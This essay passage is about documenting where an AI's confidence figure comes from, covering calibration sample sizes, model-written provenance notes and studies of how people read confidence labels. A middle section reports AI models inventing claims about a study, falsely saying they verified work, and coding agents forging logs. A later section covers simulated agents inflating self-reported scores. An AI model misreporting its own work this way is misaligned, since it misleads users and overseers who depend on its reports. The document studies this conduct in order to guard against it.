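Twenty answers are too few to distinguish a calibrated model from one that is 20 points overconfident. Two hundred would almost certainly reveal overconfidence in a model that is right only 80% of the time. Estimating a model's accuracy to within two points either way takes about 860 answers.

Only answers at or near the stated figure count towards these totals, so a test with 200 questions may contain just 20 answers at 90%. Small groups can also make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated. If a model is perfectly calibrated at 90%, its measured accuracy will differ from 90% by about five points on average over 20 answers, and by less than two over 200.

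Repeating questions can inflate the number of test cases. Sánchez graded 123 answers from each model, but they came from 41 questions, each asked three times. GPT-5.6 Sol got 83% right, which gives an uncertainty range of 75% to 89% if all 123 answers count as separate cases. If the model had given the same answer all three times, the repeats would have added no information, and the range would be 69% to 91%.

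Testing whether a model's confidence picks out its errors requires enough errors. If a model keeps its confidence on all n of its errors, the lower end of the Wilson interval for that rate is n / (n + 3.84), which exceeds 90% only when n reaches 35. If the model keeps its confidence on 95% of its errors, Cacioli calculates that it takes 139. A model that gets 95% of questions right must answer about 700 to make 35 errors, and about 2,800 to make 139. Half of Cacioli's 20 models made fewer than 35 errors. When Cacioli repeatedly drew a random half of the questions, only six of the 20 verdicts stayed the same at least 90% of the time.

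### What belongs in the note

A provenance statement needs to include at least six items for a reader to judge a figure by it. The legal duties to report accuracy would require only some of them.

- **Model version.** More training can change a model's calibration, as it did with GPT-4.
- **Elicitation protocol.** This is the prompt, answer format, scale and grading rule. It should also cover how the tester treated refusals and missing figures. If the app uses a different prompt from the test, the note should mention that first.
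- **Kind of question.** "Gardening" is too broad if the test covered tomatoes in July. Choosing cases similar enough to the gardener's is hard, but a reader who knows which cases the tester chose can at least disagree.
- **Number graded.** The relevant number is how many answers the model gave at about this confidence, excluding repeats.
- **Result.** The share of those answers that were right is more useful than the model's overall accuracy, and it should come with a range.
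- **Date.** Guidelines and winters change even if the model doesn't.

Cacioli's reporting table lists much the same things, plus the number of answers left out and the reason for any warning. A developer choosing a model needs that much detail, while the gardener needs a short version they can tap to see the rest.

Below are sample notes to go beside an "80%", one for each of its four possible histories. The garden center and its numbers are invented.

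| History | Note |
|---|---|
| Never graded | The model's own estimate (version 4.2). We haven't compared its estimates with what happened to any plants, and we know of nobody who has. |
| Graded on a benchmark | The model's own estimate. In June 2026, the developer asked version 4.2 for answers and percentages on trivia questions. Of 200 answers given at 80%, 150 were right (75%; likely range 69% to 80%). None of the questions was about plants. |
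| Graded on similar cases | In April 2026, we called 250 randomly chosen customers. Version 4.2 had told them in this app, with 90% confidence, that their fig would survive outdoors. 200 trees had live growth above the soil (80%; likely range 75% to 84%), so we show 80%. |
| Graded continuously | We call randomly chosen customers every April. Over three winters, 192 of 240 figs like yours survived (80%; likely range 74% to 85%). Last winter it was 61 of 80 (76%). All figures are for version 4.2, to which we also put the earlier winters' questions. Updated April 30, 2026. |

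The garden center can say that it hasn't tested the model itself, but it can't know that nobody else has, which is why the note for an ungraded figure ends as it does. The last sentence of the benchmark note is the most useful one for the gardener. In the continuous note, the below-average result for the last winter may be due to chance, because 61 out of 80 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 66% to 84%.

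### Who can vouch for it?

A developer tests a finished model after training it, so the model can't have learned the results in training. The model can write the note along with its answer, but only if someone puts the results in its instructions or lets it look them up.

Models are poor at predicting even their own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how they would act in different situations, such as how often they would abandon a right answer when a user objected. The predictions had almost no relation to what the models did (a correlation of 0.04). The correlation rose to 0.19 when the models saw a record of their own earlier behavior, but a separate model that read the same record reached 0.28. The models also gave rates of harmful behavior 15 points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

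A model without a test record may make one up. When Sánchez worked on the financial-documents study with Claude Fable 5, the model produced accurate tables of results and, in the same tone, three false claims about the study, including one about what a script did. It admitted the inventions only after Sánchez pointed out inconsistencies. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's own report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes the model updating a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found chatbots presenting invented output as real program output. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 86 incidents in which coding agents claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that they had, and 53 in which they forged evidence such as logs. These incidents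 show that a model's confident statement about a test is no evidence that the test took place, but because they are collected cases, they don't show how often a model would invent a calibration test.

A model can't be relied on to report even its own version number. When *STEMMA* (2026) pressed models about their identity, some named another company as their developer, most often Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The app's software can fill in the version instead, because it specifies which model to call.

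Asking a second model to check the note helps only if the record is complete. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a search returned 20 documents without disclosing its limits. An assistant concluded that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, and a model that checked the claim against the search results approved it. When the tools disclosed their limits, assistants overclaimed much less and the checkers reversed most of their verdicts. The exception was a group of cases about provenance, which suggests that disclosure alone may not keep such notes honest.

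The developer is a better source because it knows exactly which version it tested and can grade thousands of answers. But outsiders often can't check its results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that several of the strongest reported results depend on internal testing systems, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. It adds that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google on some points. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from model cards and evaluation reports, and rated 38% of them well supported and 20% unsubstantiated. The developer also doesn't know what prompt the garden center uses or what happened to its customers' trees.

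The garden center knows both, but it may not know whether the model has changed, because a developer can update a model without changing its name. The safest course is to repeat the test on a schedule rather than wait for an announcement. A small business may also have no one who would notice that refusals had been counted as errors.

An outside auditor has less reason to make the model look good but depends on what the developer and the garden center provide. Auditors also make mistakes, as Cacioli's first version shows. Two reviews done with Claude found those mistakes, so a model that can't be trusted to recall a test may still be useful for checking the test's records.

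No single party can fill in all six items well. The developer should supply the version, and the garden center should supply the prompt, the questions and the outcomes. An auditor should then regrade a random sample. The note therefore needs a seventh item stating who did the grading and whether they gain anything from a good result.

### Reasons to inflate

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) shows what can happen when those who gain from a high score also report it. In the simulation, a program gives each task to whichever of ten AI agents, which differ in quality, has the highest score. Seven agents report their quality honestly, and three exaggerate by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exaggerators have the highest scores, so they get every task. The average quality of the work is 0.55, compared with 0.68 when agents are chosen at random.

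Relying on self-reported scores is worse than chance only when there is a fair amount of dishonesty. Prakash varied the number of agents, how many of them exaggerated and by how much, and relying on the scores was worse than chance in 10 of 36 cases. In a test with real Claude models, the self-reported scores led to slightly worse work than a random choice (8.9 against 9.3 out of 10), but the test had only ten tasks.

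Prakash proposes labeling each score by its origin: reported by the agent itself, observed in use, confirmed by a trusted third party, or measured on an outside benchmark. A program could then ignore self-reported scores. In the simulation, work chosen by confirmed scores reached 0.95, but only because the simulation used each agent's true quality as its confirmed score. Prakash concedes that nobody has built a system to confirm scores. In the test with real models, confirmed scores did no better than chance.

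A developer can inflate a note while keeping every item in it true, by running several tests and publishing only the best one. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it states 90%. In a test of 20 such answers, it has about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 right. If the developer tries five prompts, testing each on a fresh set of 20, the chance that at least one reaches 18 is about 68%. Larger samples make this much harder. With 200 answers per test, the chance of getting at least 180 right is below one in 1,000. Publishing the plan before the test, and every result after it, would also help.

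### Grading every link

An honest auditor may still rely on someone else's bad data. By the time the gardener sees 80%, a customer has described a tree over the phone, an employee has typed in the outcome, and a program has matched it with last autumn's answer. In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) proposes grading every link in such a chain. The proposal is based on the work of Muslim scholars who, from the early centuries of Islam, judged reports about the Prophet Muhammad by examining each person who had passed them on.

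In Raja's system, a chain gets the grade of its weakest link, and a chain with a missing link can't rate higher than weak. Independent chains that support the same claim can raise that claim's grade. Each person or program has a separate grade for each subject. A new version of a model starts without a grade, even if the previous version had one.

Raja tried this on 20,000 statements from physics textbooks, after deliberately corrupting some of them. Each statement passed through one of two versions of a text extractor and one of two versions of a text-processing program. These four components had error rates of 1%, 2%, 15% and 18%. The system correctly graded the first three as reliable, acceptable and bad. It never graded the extractor with the 18% error rate, because too few of its statements were checked in any one subject. The system released no corrupted statements, but it released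 under 5% of all statements, because the program that checked their content could seldom determine whether they were correct.

The weakest-link rule also overrates the reliability of long chains. If each of five links corrupts 5% of the claims that pass through it, and the errors are independent, about 23% of the claims will be corrupted by the end, even though the weakest link is 95% reliable. Measurement scientists avoid this problem by adding up the uncertainty at every step, but they need a number for each step, and Raja deliberately uses broad grades because such numbers are often unavailable.

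The garden center's chain is short enough that someone could check all the links at once by calling 20 of the same customers again and comparing their answers with the outcomes in the app's record. Even if all 20 matched, as few as 84% of the entries in the whole record could be correct.

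## Do people make better decisions when they are told?

A note saying whether the gardener's 80% was tested may not help her, even if the note is accurate. She may skip it, misread it, or become so suspicious that she ignores good advice. No published experiment appears to have given some people an AI's confidence figure with a note saying whether it had been tested, and others the same figure without the note. The closest evidence comes from studies of how people read confidence labels, what they do after a warning that an AI is overconfident, and how they react to labels on the quality of health evidence.

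### Eighty-five percent of what?

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, began by interviewing eight young Americans who used chatbots weekly or daily. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

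One interviewee isn't enough to show how common that reading is, but it would be the worst one for the gardener, who would mistake an untested 80% for a test result. Interviewees also often asked how the chatbot had arrived at its score and what information it had used, which a provenance statement would tell them.

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a health question, and 59% said so for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common ways they checked answers. They were more likely to look online or read the sources.

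Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one question and its answer. The question was about a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong answer about the snake plant, for example, was to water it every day and keep it in direct sunlight. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a sentence or a percentage (85% or 30%).

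The researchers assigned the confidence labels at random. People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, and people who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62, a small difference for figures as far apart as 85% and 30%. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so participants could barely tell good advice from bad.

Participants' trust in the chatbot rose by an average of 0.45 points when they learned its answer was right and fell by an average of 1.42 when they learned it was wrong. Trust fell most after a wrong answer given with high confidence, perhaps partly because trust had started higher in those cases. This gives developers a commercial reason to avoid overconfidence, but a weak one where users seldom discover mistakes or discover them late.

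The experiment asked people for their opinions of one screenshot, and their answers had no consequences for them. Someone with a $60 tree to lose might take more notice of the label. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) looked at the choices people made when answering questions together with an AI. It reports that even then, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers.

### A warning that goes too far

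Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured decisions made with and without a warning. Participants looked at a photo and guessed whether it showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's suggestion, with a confidence percentage, and made a final choice. People working alone got about 65% of the photos right. The AI got 70% right for all three groups of 42 people, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

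In the first experiment, 126 people practiced on ten photos without learning the answers. Only 26% of those working with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident. Most thought its figures were about right.

In the second experiment, another 126 people first read a statement that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also saw the right answer after each practice photo and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. This time 74% recognized the overconfident AI. The researchers had just told them it was overconfident, yet about a quarter still gave another answer, after spending at least ten seconds on the page with the statement and ticking a box to confirm that they understood it.

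Everyone then judged 30 more photos without any feedback. In the table, "help" means the statement and the practice feedback together.

| AI's average confidence (always 70% accurate) | Adoption of its advice: no help | With help | Gain in accuracy from using it: no help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
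| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The help stopped people from relying too much on the overconfident AI. But they then adopted its advice less often than people adopted the calibrated AI's, although both AIs were right equally often. On the researchers' measures, misuse (following wrong advice) fell from 41% to 32%, while disuse (rejecting good advice) rose from 73% to 80%. People's decisions became slightly more accurate, but the gain could easily be due to chance.

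Participants had come to distrust the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures. Judging by the group averages, trust in the overconfident AI's figures fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, and trust in its answers fell by 1. Only the first drop was justified, because the answers were as accurate as before. Li et al. suggest that people judge an overconfident machine as they would an arrogant colleague.

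The statement's wording may also have contributed. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, but the AI in the experiment overstated its accuracy by only ten points. Someone who subtracted 20 points from its average confidence of 80% would get 60%, which is below both its real accuracy and the accuracy people achieved alone. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because people with the underconfident AI read an example that should have raised their trust in its answers, and their trust fell too.

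If the note included a test result, readers wouldn't have to guess how much to subtract for "overconfident." For example, if 150 of 200 answers given at 80% confidence were right, they could use 75% instead. The experiment doesn't show whether people would do that.

### Was it the statement or the feedback?

Li and colleagues gave the statement and the feedback together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. This matters to the gardener, who can get a statement but can't practice on ten trees and see the results immediately.

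In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 participants feedback but didn't tell them how accurate the AI was or whether it was calibrated. Participants watched moving dots, saw which color an AI picked as more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. The colors were equally numerous, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. After every judgment, participants learned whether they had been correct.

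With an overconfident AI, participants judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. They had learned to treat middling confidence as a sign of a mistake. When the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, they improved only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them never learned to interpret its confidence.

The task was much easier than judging a chatbot. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol put all its answers on Sánchez's easier test in the top confidence band, so practice with those bands would not have helped. The experiment shows that people can correct a biased figure without a warning, if the figure is informative and they keep seeing results.

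Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, disclosing an AI's limitations without giving feedback. They asked 418 people in Britain to judge an AI's assessments of 15 photos of moles and other skin lesions. Each assessment came with a reliability score showing how closely the photo resembled the AI's training data. Giving this score is similar to telling the gardener whether a test had included any figs. Beforehand, some participants saw no example assessments, and others saw confident or unconfident ones. One group also saw that slightly rotating or blurring a photo could greatly change the AI's assessment.

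This disclosure had no clear effect on overall trust after the researchers allowed for differences between participants, such as their general readiness to trust AI. Ratings of individual assessments differed between the group that saw the limitations and the group that saw no examples, but not consistently. The 15 cases that people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while what they had read and seen beforehand accounted for about 3%.

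These studies used different tasks, so the difference between their results proves little. Still, they suggest that much of the effect in the city-photo experiment came from feedback, so a note given without feedback may help less.

### What people assume when there is no label

Health researchers have tested something closer to a provenance statement. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, ran two experiments with 2,140 Americans in the autumn of 2020. All participants saw the same chart, which showed that eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was high, and others that it was low. In the second experiment, a third group read nothing about quality.

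On a seven-point scale, people in the second experiment rated the information's trustworthiness at 4.68 with the "high" label, 4.48 with no label and 4.07 with the "low" label. Compared with no label, only the "low" label made a statistically significant difference. Schneider and colleagues conclude that without a label, people respond as if the evidence were of high quality.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the numbers support. The unlabeled chart scored about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high." The true difference between "high" and no label could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.42 points, and 0.42 is as large as the measured difference between no label and "low." People may also have assumed the evidence was middling and then reacted more strongly to bad news than to good, a possibility Schneider and colleagues mention. Under either explanation, readers trust weak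 evidence more when it has no label than when it is labeled honestly.

The label changed what people thought more than what they planned to do. In the first experiment, people who read "low" were less likely to say they would wear eye protection in busy places than those who read "high" (3.47 versus 3.85). In the second, the labels had no clear effect on these plans.

*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments that the same team ran earlier in 2020 with 6,489 people in Britain. Participants read an estimate of how many out of every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some also read about the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. One group read that the quality was uncertain and "could be high or could be low."

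A "high" label had no clear effect on trust in three of four comparisons with an unlabeled estimate. The exception was in the second experiment, where a version that mentioned a high level of expert agreement raised trust slightly. The same version did not raise trust in the third. In the final experiment, a plain "low" label reduced trust by 0.31 standard deviations and an "uncertain" label reduced it by 0.22. The drop for "uncertain" could have been due to chance, but the same label had reduced trust by 0.36 in the previous experiment, which had larger groups. In both experiments, the "uncertain" label also made people less willing to use the estimate in decisions. The unlabeled estimate was again about two-thirds of the way up from "low" to "high."

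The "uncertain" label is the closest of these to a note that a confidence figure is untested. An untested 80% could be accurate or badly wrong, and people who read a similar note about a fatality rate treated the rate much as they treated evidence they knew to be poor. Adding a reason, such as a lack of data, did not measurably change the effect of any label. Readers of a provenance statement may likewise notice the word "untested" and ignore the explanation after it.

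### From a fatality rate to a chatbot

People might trust a chatbot less than a health statistic. The British participants saw the fatality rate without a named source, so they had no reputation to judge it by. Chatbot users usually know that their answers come from a chatbot. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% of respondents had received at least one inaccurate answer from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Respondents averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale, near the middle, when asked whether they assumed AI responses were accurate unless proven otherwise.

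Giving the fig an 80% chance of living also leaves room for doubt, unlike simply stating that it will live. The gardener may be satisfied with that and not wonder whether the 80% itself is right.

The city-photo experiments suggest that people assume an AI's confidence is accurate when they are told nothing about its calibration. Participants in that position mostly judged the AI's figures appropriate even when they were ten points too high or too low. Telling participants that the AI was overconfident reduced their trust, while telling them it was well calibrated changed little. The health labels showed the same imbalance, though in the AI experiments the statements came with feedback and the groups were small. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for the confidence level itself. In its study of breast cancer diagnosis,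 low AI confidence significantly reduced trust and agreement with the AI, while high confidence raised trust only slightly.

How people interpret a missing label also depends on the labels around it. Schneider and colleagues (2022) suggest that where people expect a quality label, its absence may become a warning sign. Research on misinformation suggests the opposite effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect," in which warnings on some posts make the posts without warnings more believable, even after researchers explain the labeling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a related experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people more skeptical of true claims illustrated with those images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones.

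A garden center that put notes only on its untested figures could therefore make every other figure look tested. If it put notes only on its tested figures, customers might not understand why the rest had none. It could avoid both problems by putting a note on every figure.

### The nearest thing to a "tested" label

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) calls the relationship between calibration, AI-assisted decisions and trust relatively under-explored, and there is even less research on labels for calibration. Li and colleagues studied the closest match to a "tested" label, a statement telling people that the AI was well calibrated. People who read it and got feedback trusted and used the AI about as much as people who got neither.

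However, with 42 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The effects of the health labels were about half that size or smaller. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from a "tested" label, but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on a whole system. In the study, 520 people imagined investing part of an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser, some read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences, and some read neither. The labels had almost no effect on trust. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed had a much larger effect.

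*AI, Take the Wheel* is more favorable. It reports that labels giving clinicians calibration information about a medical tool help them match their trust to the tool's performance. But it takes this finding from a 2020 paper by other researchers and did not test such labels itself. These labels also describe a tool as a whole, like the source attributes in the American hospital rule, and don't give the history of a particular figure.

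A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could show people the same stated confidence of 80% with a note that it was tested, a note that it was untested, or no note, and ask them to make a choice that costs them money if it goes wrong. They would need about 175 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The 80% should be accurate for some participants and far too high for others, because a note that reduces trust equally in both cases may look effective in a survey without improving anyone's decisions.

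A study should also record whether people look anything up. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three ways of displaying a model's uncertainty about its answer. One led people to click fewer links, search the web less, and report relying more on the AI. Similarly, a gardener who reads that someone has tested the model's 80% confidence figure might not ask a neighbor about her fig.

### Readers other than the gardener

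Even if most people ignore the note, others may still use it. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), interviewees worried that the technical measures on AI labels would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. They thought developers already trusted the systems they build. An auditor or a hospital's purchasing committee has more reason to read the measures than ordinary users or developers do.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that developers should test their own models but can't earn trust by vouching for themselves. It proposes independent certifiers who would turn technical results into an indicator that buyers could compare. These certifiers could check each claim in a provenance statement. For example, if a garden center states that it called 250 customers, the certifier can ask for the call records. An app that shows only "80%" makes no claim about testing that a certifier could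 check.

The paper concedes that certifiers can be influenced by the industry they inspect, and that certification is of little use unless buyers act on it. The American hospital rule had the second problem, since nobody could show that its disclosures had led hospitals to choose better tools. The case for auditors is therefore reasonable but mostly untested.

Software can't use a written statement about testing the way a person can, but it can use the same information in machine-readable form. If each confidence score came with a record of the kinds of question it had been tested on, a program that automatically accepts high-confidence answers could accept them only for those kinds and send the rest to a person. That person could have caught the extra errors that Alves and Vermeersch's probe let through on new material.

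The reviews would take a lot of work. About 12% of the answers that the probe accepted on new material were wrong, so someone would have to check 1,000 accepted answers to catch about 120 mistakes. The programmer also has to decide what the program should do when the record is missing. If it accepts the answer anyway, it will always treat a missing record as assurance.

### When distrust is the right response

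People trusted the fatality rate less when they read that the evidence was poor or uncertain. The label is meant to have this effect, although in a survey it may look like a drawback of disclosure. Distrust is a problem only when it goes too far, as it did with the city photos, or leads to a worse choice.

The gardener can work out roughly when to distrust an untested 80%. Suppose, as before, that trees given this figure survive at a rate of either 85% or 55%. If the rate is 85%, leaving a $60 tree unwrapped costs her $9 on average, so buying the $15 wrap wastes $6. If the rate is 55%, leaving it unwrapped costs $27, so skipping the wrap wastes $12. Buying the wrap is the better policy if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the lower rate is the true one. That much doubt is reasonable, given how overconfident several models were on unfamiliar tasks.

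If the wrap cost $30, it would be a bad buy at either rate, and a note that frightened her into buying it would leave her worse off than no note. An app that had both prices could prevent this by adding that the wrap is worth buying only if she thinks the tree is more likely to die than to live.
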